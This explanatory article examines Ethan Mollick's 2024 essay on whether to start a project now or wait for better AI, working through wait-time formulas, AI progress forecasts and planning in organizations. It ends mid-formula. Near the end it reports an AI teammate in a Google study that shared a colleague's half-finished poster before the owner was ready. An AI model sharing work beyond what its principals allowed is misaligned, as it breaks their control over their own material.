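# Ethan Mollick's "Wait Calculation": Whether to Start a Project Now or Wait for Better AI

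## What Mollick argued in January 2024

A wait calculation compares starting a project now with starting it later, when better technology would make the work quicker or easier. On 16 January 2024, Ethan Mollick applied the idea to artificial intelligence in a short essay, *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*. He asked whether people about to begin a long project, such as a novel, business software, a startup or an academic paper, should wait until AI could do more of the work.

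Mollick is an associate professor of management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, where he studies how AI affects work, entrepreneurship and education. The Wharton School's profile *Ethan Mollick* also lists him as co-director of its Generative AI Labs. The essay appeared in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. Mollick admitted that it was an awkward time to make predictions. OpenAI had released GPT-4, the large language model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in March 2023, and nothing better had come out since, though several companies were promising to surpass it.

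The essay opens with a journey to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. Mollick writes that the trip would take 12,000 years with today's rockets, while a fusion-powered ship, which is possible in theory, could make it in under fifty. A crew that left now would arrive after any fusion ship that left within the next 11,950 years or so. Both the example and the name "wait calculation" appear in *Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy, 2006). Mollick thought the same reasoning applied to AI because it was improving very fast and could help with so many kinds of work.

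### The projects that could have waited

His evidence came from his own career. He and the board game designer Justin Gary had made the Breakthrough Game, which takes a team through divergent thinking (producing many ideas) and convergent thinking (narrowing them down). One box has everything three to six players need for a session of 60 to 90 minutes, according to Think Like Game Designer's *The Breakthrough Game*. Mollick reports that teams often had a dozen or more good ideas after an hour, and that he and Gary frequently talked about an improved version.

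After GPT-4 came out, Mollick tried the process without people. He wrote a custom version of ChatGPT, essentially a saved set of instructions with documents attached, to lead the model through the same two kinds of thinking. It produces a Word document with a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. More than a thousand people used it within days.

GPT-4 removed the need for a second edition of the game, which Mollick had discussed but not yet built. The first edition already worked. Mollick does not say how many hours waiting would have saved, and he compares "good" ideas from the teams with "potential" ideas from the software.

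Mollick's other, larger example is Wharton Interactive, which he had helped build for nearly a decade and which makes games and simulations for teaching business skills. Tens of thousands of students have used his games, according to Wharton Interactive's profile *Ethan Mollick*. Each game took a great deal of work, so the team also put a huge effort into toolkits that would let other people make teaching games more easily. By January 2024 a written prompt could do much of what had required elaborate custom software, and Mollick offered readers a negotiation tutor that combined instruction and simulation. He and his colleagues later built PitchQuest, a prototype in which several AI agents play the mentor, the investor and the evaluator for a student practising a startup pitch.

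Mollick called this account an oversimplification. He wrote that his team could not have made the new tools without first doing the hard intellectual work of learning to build such games by hand. The team also still relied on expert fiction writers, coders and designers. This makes "we could have waited" a much weaker claim, because a team that had waited through that decade would have known far less about what to ask GPT-4 for.

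### Did GPT-4 beat most people at innovation?

The Breakthrough Game example depends on Mollick's statement that GPT-4 "beat most humans at innovation". His main evidence, which he had presented in an earlier post, *Automating Creativity*, was a contest at Wharton. *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with students at inventing products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. Mollick is a co-author of the fullest account of the contest, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026).

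The researchers randomly chose 200 of the product ideas that 50 MBA students had produced in 2021, before chatbots could help them, and had GPT-4 write another 200. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product. The average purchase probability was 40.4% for the students' ideas and 46.4% for GPT-4's, or 49.3% when the prompt included six successful ideas from earlier classes. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. The ratings hardly changed when the researchers had a model rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, so writing style does not explain the gap.

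So Mollick was right about ideas, at least for cheap consumer products. But innovation also includes carrying ideas out, and the evidence on that is less favorable. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) randomly assigned 43 expert researchers to each carry out a research idea written by either an expert or a language model. Reviewers' scores fell significantly more between proposal and finished project for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many measures.

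The claim about "most humans" holds up better on some tests than on others. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies and found no significant difference between AI and people. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models with 100,000 people on a test that asks for ten words as unlike each other as possible. At its most random setting, GPT-4 had a higher average score than 72% of the participants. But the more creative half of the participants averaged higher than any model released up to June 2025. Mollick had already written in his post that very creative people would beat the AI, at least for now.

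The weak point was variety, which matters a great deal in brainstorming because an innovator keeps only the best idea. Eleven days after the essay, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, measured how alike the ideas in each pool were. They used cosine similarity, a score on which 1 means that two texts match in meaning and numbers near 0 mean that they have little in common. The students' pool scored 0.243, while GPT-4's pools scored between 0.255 and 0.432, depending on which of 35 prompting strategies the researchers used. The best strategy was to have the model list short ideas, make them bolder and more different from each other, and then write them up. Mollick's brainstorming tool also worked in stages, so it may have avoided the highest similarity, though he reported no measurements of its output.

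Later models narrowed the gap unevenly. On a scale where higher means more varied, Terwiesch and colleagues put the students at 0.773, the original GPT-4 at 0.585 and the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 at 0.756. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored only 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organizers. Mixing ideas from four companies' models gave 0.763, which is statistically indistinguishable from the students' score. The newest model in that comparison dates from February 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Some evidence suggests that size alone will not close the gap. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models and found that larger ones did better on the ten-word test, but that the gains shrank as models grew. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*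 (2026) still describes a much narrower range of research proposals from models than from people.

Someone deciding in January 2024 whether to wait for more varied product ideas could have closed most of the gap by waiting three months, or by using a better prompt that same month.

### Four questions before starting

Mollick then turns to the reader's own project. He writes that a novel and a typical software project both take many months, and that AI could already do both reasonably well, though far below expert level. He proposes four questions for such work, which he says people can answer without formal mathematics.

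Mollick first asked how long the project would realistically take, then how much further AI could advance in that time. He guessed that models would become significantly better than GPT-4, with some chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can beat humans at most tasks. He also thought people who had spent less than ten hours trying to get real work done with GPT-4 were badly placed to judge, because they did not know what it could already do or where it failed.

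The third question is how much time the newer AI would save, so that the finishing dates with and without waiting can be compared. A novel might take eighteen months if started today, with a better model due in six months. If that model would cut the work to ten months, a writer who waits would finish in sixteen months, two months earlier. If it would cut the work only to fourteen months, the writer would finish in twenty months, two months later.

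One reader commented under the essay that a team building software, unlike a starship crew, can upgrade along the way. The team can switch to a new model on the day it comes out and keep its data, its tests and its understanding of the problem. The reader concluded that teams should be ready to adopt progress as it arrives. Mollick's wording partly allows for this, since he asks about the AIs that appear between now and the end of the project, and some of those will arrive while the work is under way.

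His last question is whether AI will be able to do the whole project before it ends, or whether the project's meaning will change. Comparing finishing dates does not help answer this. People still play chess although computers beat them easily, so a machine's ability to do a task does not settle whether a person should do it, though it may change why or how they do. Mollick (2024), in *AI's ability to write for us*, an extract from his book *Co-Intelligence* that appeared three months later, expected every office application to gain a button that drafts the user's work. He expected people to press it because a blank page is hard, and foresaw a crisis of meaning as a result. Someone planning a project that consists largely of writing reports would want to consider what purpose the reports will serve once everyone can have AI draft them.

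### Reasons to ignore the answer

Mollick then warns that the calculation can be dangerous and that readers may want to ignore it entirely. One danger is what he calls a learning trap, in which a person who puts off work until AI can do it never learns how the work is done. He writes that he could not have got an AI to help him develop a game without having spent years building games. He adds that a project taken on in order to learn should include more experiments than one meant only to produce a result.

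Kennedy used the phrase "incentive trap" for a civilization that keeps postponing its voyages because each crew expects a later, faster one to overtake it. Mollick applies the idea to an individual's motivation to start a project. If AI will be better next year, it will probably be better still the year after, so anyone who postpones a project for that reason in January will have the same reason to postpone it in December. Kennedy showed mathematically that, under steady growth, one departure date is better than all the others. Mollick offers no such date and instead tells readers to consider their own motivation and goals.

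Mollick also speaks of the intrinsic joy of doing things, and argues that effort can be worthwhile even when the calculation correctly shows that waiting would save it. Anyone who compares finishing dates is treating hours of work purely as something to minimize. That is fair for a tax return but works poorly for a novel that someone wants to write, because the writing is part of what the writer gets out of it.

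His later writing supports this. In *Choosing to Stay Human*, from May 2026, he recalled the rewrites and mean online comments that had helped form his prose style. He wrote that AI would now let him skip all that, but he would lose something that had turned out to matter to his career and his happiness. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, a month later, he said he had drafted every chapter of his new book himself because he wanted to give his own views in his own voice, and because readers expected that of him. But he also said that AI was not a great long-form writer. A better model could remove that reason, but the others would remain.

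The argument applies less to organizations. A company that needs new billing software gets no enjoyment from coding it, even if its programmers do. For the company, the incentive trap is mostly the risk of postponing the project forever.

Mollick also cautioned that the forecast could be wrong. He told readers to take into account the many skeptics who thought that progress would soon end or that much of AI's apparent success was a mirage. A person who waits for a model that never comes has lost the time and still has no project.

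Mollick advised readers not to take wait calculations too seriously and said he would not let one keep him from anything he wanted to do. But he thought nobody could responsibly launch an AI project, whether a startup or an internal system, without considering coming developments in AI, since the task might change or become obsolete partway through.

Mollick leaves the choice between starting now and waiting to the reader, and tells no one to postpone anything. The only projects he says could have waited are his own, in hindsight. The essay is still easy to misread as advice to delay, because its first half keeps repeating "we could have waited". Another reader worried in the comments that people would confuse "wait" with "don't". Mollick himself was still building with AI. The essay links to three tools he had just helped make, for brainstorming, practising negotiation and drafting academic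 papers, and all of them ran on the model he expected others to surpass soon.

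## The arithmetic of waiting

Mollick uses four questions to have people compare when they would finish with and without waiting, but *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* gives no formula. A single formula covers its two examples from outside AI, the starship and the very long computation. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked it out for computers in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They wrote the paper partly as a joke, in two days according to its footnote, but the mathematics is sound. They call waiting "slacking" and suggest spending the time at the beach.

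They start from Moore's law, the observation that the computing power a given sum buys doubles at regular intervals, which they take to be 18 months. A researcher with a fixed budget buys one computer and uses it until the job ends. Let N be the number of months the job would take on today's computers, s the number of months the researcher waits before buying, and d the doubling time. The job then ends after

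s + N × 2^(−s/d) months.

The first term is the waiting time and the second is the computing time. Another month of waiting shortens the computing time by roughly (ln 2)/d of its length, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. With a doubling time d of 18 months, that is about 1/26. If a job would take more than 26 months on the latest computer, each month of waiting therefore cuts more than a month of computing, and the job finishes sooner. Waiting delays a shorter job because each month cuts less than a month of computing. Gottbrath and colleagues call this threshold, d/ln 2, the critical timescale, or t_c.

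Anyone with a longer job should wait until new computers have brought it down to t_c, and then start. The best wait is

s* = t_c × ln(N/t_c) months,

and the job ends t_c months after that. In the paper's example, a job that would take 41.2 months today should start after 12 months. It then runs for 26 months and ends 3.25 months sooner than it would have done with an immediate start. That is a saving of only 8% in the finishing date, though the computer runs for 15 months less.

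*Simulations* (2012) repeats the formula under the heading "When not to compute" and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. A researcher who is waiting when that happens will have lost time without getting a faster computer.

### The same formula for starships

The computing paper came more than six years before the starship one, although Mollick writes that the Barnard's Star journey was the first use of the calculation and that the logic turned out to apply elsewhere. The story of travelers overtaken by a faster ship is older than both papers. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, points to A. E. van Vogt's "Far Centaurus" of 1944, in which a crew reaches Alpha Centauri after 500 years and finds that people who left later have already settled there. In 2006 Kennedy added the name "wait calculation"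 and a worked departure date.

Kennedy's equation has the same form, with the speed of travel in place of the speed of computing. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, quotes the example at length. Mollick's figure of 12,000 years for the journey assumes a speed of 150 kilometers per second, about ten times that of the New Horizons probe at Pluto's orbit, so today's rockets would take longer. If speed doubles every 100 years, t_c is 144 years. The best time to leave is then about 638 years from now, and the crew arrives about 782 years from now.

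Kennedy also gives a rougher plan, a 690-year wait and a 100-year voyage, which arrives only eight years later. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's optimum as a wait of about 635 years and a voyage of 145, for growth of about 1.4% a year. That rate agrees with speed doubling every 100 years if it describes energy, because a ship's energy rises with the square of its speed. The exact departure date matters little. By the formula, leaving a century too early delays arrival by 44 years, and leaving a century too late delays it by 28.

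Kennedy saw the minimum as a reason to leave on time. A crew that leaves before that date can expect a later ship to overtake it. Once the date comes, nobody who leaves later will arrive sooner, so there is no more reason to wait. Kennedy thought it wrong to delay further in the hope of a breakthrough, such as Mollick's fusion ship, because the overall growth rate already reflects many discoveries and a single one is unlikely to change it much. If growth slows, leaving earlier may prove to have been better. When commenters on Centauri Dreams took the paper as an argument for staying put, Kennedy replied that almost all of them had missed the point.

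Heller used a much shorter doubling time of about 15 years, based on the top speeds of vehicles from the first steam locomotive in 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe in 2015. Heller found that waiting gains nothing once a trip takes about 22 years or less, which matches the critical timescale of 15/ln 2, or 21.6 years. Although the formula is exact, its answer depends on the assumed growth rate. With Heller's doubling time, and ignoring the limit set by the speed of light, the best wait for Kennedy's 12,000-year journey falls from 638 years to about 137.

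The calculation also assumes that progress will continue even if people wait. Another commenter on Centauri Dreams had run a year-long computation in 1982 on a $100,000 machine, and estimated that a cheap home computer could now do it in under two hours. But if everyone had waited for that home computer, the sales that paid for its development would have collapsed. A single research group or novelist can ignore this, because progress in computers or AI will continue without them.

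### A twelve-month project

Applying the formula to AI requires knowing how quickly AI speeds up work. As an illustration only, suppose that AI doubles the speed of a whole project every 3.6 months. That figure comes from a different quantity, the time horizon, which the AI evaluation organization METR uses to track progress. *METR Time Horizons* puts the time horizon's growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

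The critical timescale is then 5.2 months. A project that would take 12 months with today's AI should start after 4.3 months and would finish at month 9.5. With a doubling time of seven months, the best wait for the same project is less than two months and brings the finish forward by only about five days. With a doubling time above 8.3 months, the team should start at once.

Even the 3.6-month figure is too optimistic as a measure of working speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model whose horizon grows from five hours to ten can finish longer tasks, but someone still has to choose the tasks, check the results and repair the failures.

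In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways, so each failure takes more work to fix. Some tasks are worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. To convert horizons into speedups, researchers would have to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves. In July, METR (2026) still said that it is very difficult to run an accurate experiment on researchers' productivity.

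Many projects also contain work that AI barely speeds up, such as interviews, approvals or laboratory trials. Suppose such work takes six of the twelve months, and the speed of AI-assisted work on the rest doubles every 3.6 months. If the AI-assisted work has to come first, the best wait is about three weeks, which shortens the project by less than two days. If the team can do the slow half first, it should start at once. By the time it reaches the other half, better AI will have cut that work from six months to 1.9, so the project will take 7.9 months instead of twelve.

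The smooth curve can also be wrong in the opposite direction, because AI may take over a task in one step, which is the subject of Mollick's fourth question. If a model that can do the whole job almost instantly arrives in month 8, a team that waits finishes in month 8, whatever the doubling time. Mollick's brainstorming tool was close to an example of this.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for such jumps in ordinary office work. They collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers, who judged AI answers to text-based job tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, leading models gave answers usable without edits about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Success fell slowly as tasks took people longer, by about seven percentage points for a task ten times as long.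 It falls much more steeply on METR's software tasks, so a better model can go from usually failing to usually succeeding at software tasks of a given length.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI mostly improves gradually. But an average over thousands of tasks can rise gradually while individual tasks go from unusable to usable with a single release. Most of the study's tasks take people one to ten hours, so it is weak evidence about a project that takes a year.

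### Changing engines in flight

The formula assumes that the tools stay the same from start to finish. That is true of a starship, but it need not be true of an AI project, as the reader who objected under Mollick's essay pointed out.

Suppose that upgrades are free and immediate. The speed of work then keeps growing during the project, and after T months it is 2^(T/d) times what it was at the start. Adding up the work over those months gives t_c × (2^(T/d) − 1). The project ends when this total reaches N, which happens at

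T = t_c × ln(1 + N/t_c).

For the twelve-month project, that is 6.2 months. A team that waits gets nothing done in the meantime, and once it starts, it works at the same speed as a team that started right away, so it can never finish first, however fast AI improves.

Real projects can usually upgrade some things midway but not others. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked through such a case for the long computations that produce AI models. They asked how long before a deadline a developer should start, given that later runs can use better chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. If nothing can change during the run, the best length is one divided by the combined growth rate of all three, which is t_c in another form. At the growth rates they estimated, that length was 6.5 months.

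If the developer can spend new money on better chips during the run but has to keep the original algorithm, the best length rises to 10.2 months. If the calculation leaves out the algorithm, growing budgets don't affect the best length, because the developer can spend the money as it arrives. Epoch AI, which published the study, later put the limit at about nine months. It left out growing budgets because it believes developers can now add chips midway. A team has little reason to wait for improvements it can adopt later, so the case for waiting depends on the choices it can't change after starting.

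Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, quantifies this as upgrade capture, the share of later AI improvement that a system already in place can use without being rebuilt. If the twelve-month project gains only a fixed share of the speed that AI adds after the start, starting at once still gives the earliest finish when that share is above about 35%, even on the very fast forecast of a 3.6-month doubling time. At 35%, the project takes eight months.

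Parts of the same project can fare very differently as AI improves. Wharton Interactive's custom software gained little from better AI, but the team's knowledge of how to teach through games remained useful.

### Finishing sooner or working less

Waiting can save labor even when upgrades are free. The table compares plans for the same illustrative project, which would take twelve months at today's speed, assuming that speed doubles every 3.6 months.

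| Plan | Finishes at month | Months of work |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, keep the same tools | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Start at month 4.3, keep the same tools | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| Start now, upgrade freely | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Start at month 6, upgrade freely | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Start at month 12, upgrade freely | 13.1 | 1.1 |

A team that upgrades freely and starts at month 6 finishes 2.6 months later than one that starts now, but does 3.4 months less work. Waiting could be worthwhile if the team has other useful work for those six months and nobody needs the result early.

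As the last row shows, the work keeps shrinking for as long as AI improves, so someone who cares only about effort will always do better by waiting another month and will never start. This is the incentive trap. Kennedy's formula has a best departure date only because the crew wants to arrive soon.

The best starting date depends on how much delay a person would accept to save a month of work. Someone who would accept exactly one month should wait 4.3 months, then work for 3.6 and finish at month 7.9. If a month of delay does at least as much harm as 2.3 months of extra work, the project should start at once. A company losing customers because it has no product could easily be in that position, and so could a novelist who enjoys the work.

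## How good and how fast: the forecasts the calculation needs

Anyone who compares finishing dates has to guess what later AI will be able to do and when it will arrive. Mollick phrases these as two questions, "How good?" and "How fast?". In January 2024 he answered them with a remark by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, two dates from a forecasting site, and his own estimate.

### GPT-5 and artificial general intelligence

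Altman had apparently told a group of entrepreneurs a few days earlier that building around GPT-4's limitations would be a mistake, because GPT-5 would fix most of them. *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* gives no date for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. A novelist would have had to wait almost nineteen months for it, longer than the eighteen months the novel in the earlier example would have taken.

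Altman was largely right about short, well-defined software tasks. METR (2026) estimated in January that GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about four minutes, and GPT-5 on tasks that take 214 minutes. Much of that improvement came before GPT-5, since OpenAI's o3 had reached 121 minutes in the spring of 2025. But GPT-5 was still unreliable. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Software written in 2024 to catch GPT-4's mistakes would still have been useful.

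The essay's two dates came from what Mollick called "one of the key markets", which put "weak" AGI a little over two years away and full AGI within a decade. His description fits a pair of questions on Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts without betting money. For weak AGI, a single system has to pass a Turing test by typed conversation, solve a set of pronoun puzzles, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Mollick described the standard as the 75th percentile of human abilities across subjects, which would be much harder to meet.

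The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that they have one, according to a 2023 copy of the rules. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The question could therefore stay open long after models become capable enough, if nobody puts one system through all four tests.

The forecast date for weak AGI kept getting later. In December 2024 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2026. By August 2025 the question was still open, and the median had moved to April 2027. Nineteen months after Mollick's essay, the expected remaining wait had shrunk by only about six months. The forecast for full AGI has held up better so far. A February 2026 copy of that question on Longterm Wiki has an estimate of April 2033, which is still within Mollick's decade.

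### Was progress better than exponential?

Mollick's estimate was more useful than Altman's remark or the Metaculus dates. He expected models "significantly better than GPT-4" and thought the pace of the past year would hold, at least for now. Both predictions were right, and progress later sped up.

The best long record is METR's time horizon, which was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

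The essay also describes AI as growing "at a better-than-exponential pace". Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so in better-than-exponential growth the doubling time keeps getting shorter. AI's doubling time has shortened. In January, METR estimated it at 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

But there was little sign of this when Mollick wrote. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and a plain exponential fitted much better than one that accelerates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the acceleration to the reasoning models released later in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. On three of four measures, these models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Mollick's phrase was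 therefore premature in January 2024 but became accurate later, at least for programming and mathematics, which dominate those three measures. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Some of the speedup may come from how METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through that range between mid-2024 and early 2025, which would make progress in those months look faster than it was.

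For a wait calculation, the doubling time matters more than the exact horizon, and it is also more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) tried different ways of treating uncertainty in the human completion times, and each changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

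### Software and novels

In his 2024 book *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick told readers that they were using the worst AI they would ever use. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (20 October 2026), he says this has remained literally true. He counts twenty models that have held the lead since GPT-4, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Another 160 or so never led but are also better than GPT-4 was at its release, and nineteen of the 180 or so can run on a smartphone. The cost of a correct answer on a test of graduate-level science has fallen from 30 cents to 0.04 cents.

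The same review calls AI "still quite a bad long-form writer". The essay treated a novel and a typical software project as similar cases, but waiting a year or two would have made many software projects much quicker. A novelist who started waiting in January 2024 for a model that writes good novels would still be waiting almost three years later. The calculation therefore needs a separate forecast of how good AI will be at each kind of work, and a general measure of AI progress can badly mislead someone whose project is not mostly code.

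One reason for the difference is that developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check. Success at choosing a research direction, for example, is hard to define and slow to confirm. METR tested some work of this kind in its November update by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

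AI models also do worse at ordinary office work than their benchmark scores suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though the six included the two models that score highest on its general index of capabilities.

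Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader case from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. Naam compares the length of tasks, in human working time, that models complete successfully 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, while the company data give about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. The gap may be smaller, because the 26.7 hours is converted from Epoch's index rather than measured, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Still, a team whose work is as messy as OpenAI's should expect much less from the next model than METR's curve suggests.

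Mollick also argued in 2026 that existing models would change work even if development stopped. This weakens the case for waiting, since today's AI may already have made a project short enough to start. If current models had cut a project to five months, waiting would not get it finished sooner, even if the speed of work doubled every 3.6 months.

### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

When Mollick cautions that forecasts may be wrong, he considers only those that expect too much of AI. The strongest skeptical argument of 2024 was that making models bigger no longer improved them much. That November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued.

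OpenAI has since published data that partly support this. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) compare 13 of its models by log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case from OpenAI's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but AI kept improving during that period because reasoning models brought large gains. Pretraining progress has also sped up since February 2026, with log-perplexity falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before.

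Forecasts have also predicted much slower progress than occurred. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with an unreleased Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs by the next day (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

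Only days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus was that someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, adds that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before. Häggström also recalls that in September 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve it.

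The Metaculus forecast of 2035 was wrong and probably also out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many forecasters do not keep revising their numbers, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. The estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Within about a week of the proof, the odds on real-money markets that someone would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz called an overreaction.

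Specialists who follow AI closely also have trouble forecasting its progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a model released in February, though with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, said that her forecasts from less than two months earlier felt much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original guess, but METR had by then moved to harder tasks.

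The harm from a wrong forecast depends on whether a person has waited or started. Take the twelve-month project again, with tools that cannot change once work begins. Someone who expects AI to double the speed of work every 3.6 months will wait 4.3 months and plan to finish at month 9.5. If the doubling time turns out to be seven months, the project will end at about month 12.1, only a few days later than if it had started at once. If progress stops altogether, it will end at month 16.3, delayed by the full length of the wait.

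Someone who expects no progress will start immediately and finish at month 12. If the speed of work in fact doubles every 3.6 months and the project can't switch models, that is 2.5 months later than with the best plan. If the project can use new models as they come out, it will end at month 6.2, and the wrong forecast will have caused no delay. For a project that can upgrade, overestimating progress therefore usually causes more delay than underestimating it.

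The exception is a sudden jump like the Riemann proof. If a model that can do the whole job arrives in month 8, someone who started right away will finish no later than someone who waited, but will have spent eight months on work the model could have done. Someone who waits for such a jump risks much more, because nobody can predict whether it will come in eight months or ten years.

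## What fast progress does to plans in organizations and research

A better model can shorten the rest of a project, but it can also make finished work useless. On 1 October, Mollick (2026) admitted in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had recently got something "fairly large wrong". For a year he had written that people would have to manage groups of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) much as they manage a company. He expected that deciding which agent does what and how the agents work together would take careful design.

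OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, changed his mind. Thousands of agents solved it in 88 hours, exchanging about 2.7 million messages. OpenAI chose the goals, split the agents into a few groups and redirected them once. Its coding agent, Codex, passed the best ideas between groups, and the agents coordinated themselves within each group.

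Mollick says he fell into a pattern that the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in 2019 as the Bitter Lesson. Researchers build their own expertise into an AI system, which helps for a while, but general methods that use more computation tend to beat it in the end. Mollick gives two more examples. Companies put a huge effort into systems that feed a model the right information at the right time, and then models learned to look for it themselves. People also wrote elaborate templates and chains of prompts to guide a model through a task step by step, but newer models planned the steps better on their own.

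The Navier–Stokes agents worked with each other on a problem with a clear goal, but agents that work among people still need more guidance. At the end of November, *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) described a study in which Google researchers placed an AI teammate on more than 20 teams for five months. The agent got a lot of work done, but when a colleague asked in passing about a poster, it shared a link to the half-finished version before the poster's owner was ready to show it. A company that spent 2025 designing how agents hand work to each other has probably lost much of that effort, but its rules about what an agent may share, and with whom, are still useful.

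An anonymous developer at a large technology company goes further in the 2026 blog post *The wAIt equation* and advises against building tools for running agents unless that is your job. Such tools mostly work around the weaknesses of current models, and their makers have to retune them with every release. Several of the developer's friends spent all of 2026 on them and delivered nothing to customers. The developer recommends using AI to keep building products, working in small pieces of code and still reading them. Those products benefit from each new model anyway, and their makers learn about their customers in the meantime.

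This is one person's impression of a few colleagues, and the advice is too sweeping for small tools. A prompt template that takes a day to write and saves an hour a day saves more time than it took within two working weeks, even if the next model then makes it useless. An agent framework that takes a team a year to build has to stay useful through several model releases to be worth building.

### Deploy, pilot or wait

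A company that installs AI in its operations often commits itself to a supplier, a way of handling data and a set of controls, and changing them later can be expensive. Besides starting or waiting, the company can run a pilot, a limited trial that lets it learn without committing fully. Tewari compares the three choices in a mathematical model. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investor in AI and business software, and discloses possibly holding investments whose value the subject could affect. The paper is pure theory and has no data on how real companies fared.

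The model has two dates. AI's usefulness is m0 today and M at the later date. Nobody knows M in advance, but its average is μ. The firm's own ability to use AI is k0, and A is the scale of the use. In each period a working system earns A times the firm's ability times AI's usefulness. Installing it costs I, which the firm can't recover, and δ is the weight the firm gives to later money. Deploying now is worth

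D = A·k0·m0 − I + δ·A·(k0 + d)·[m0 + ρ(μ − m0)].

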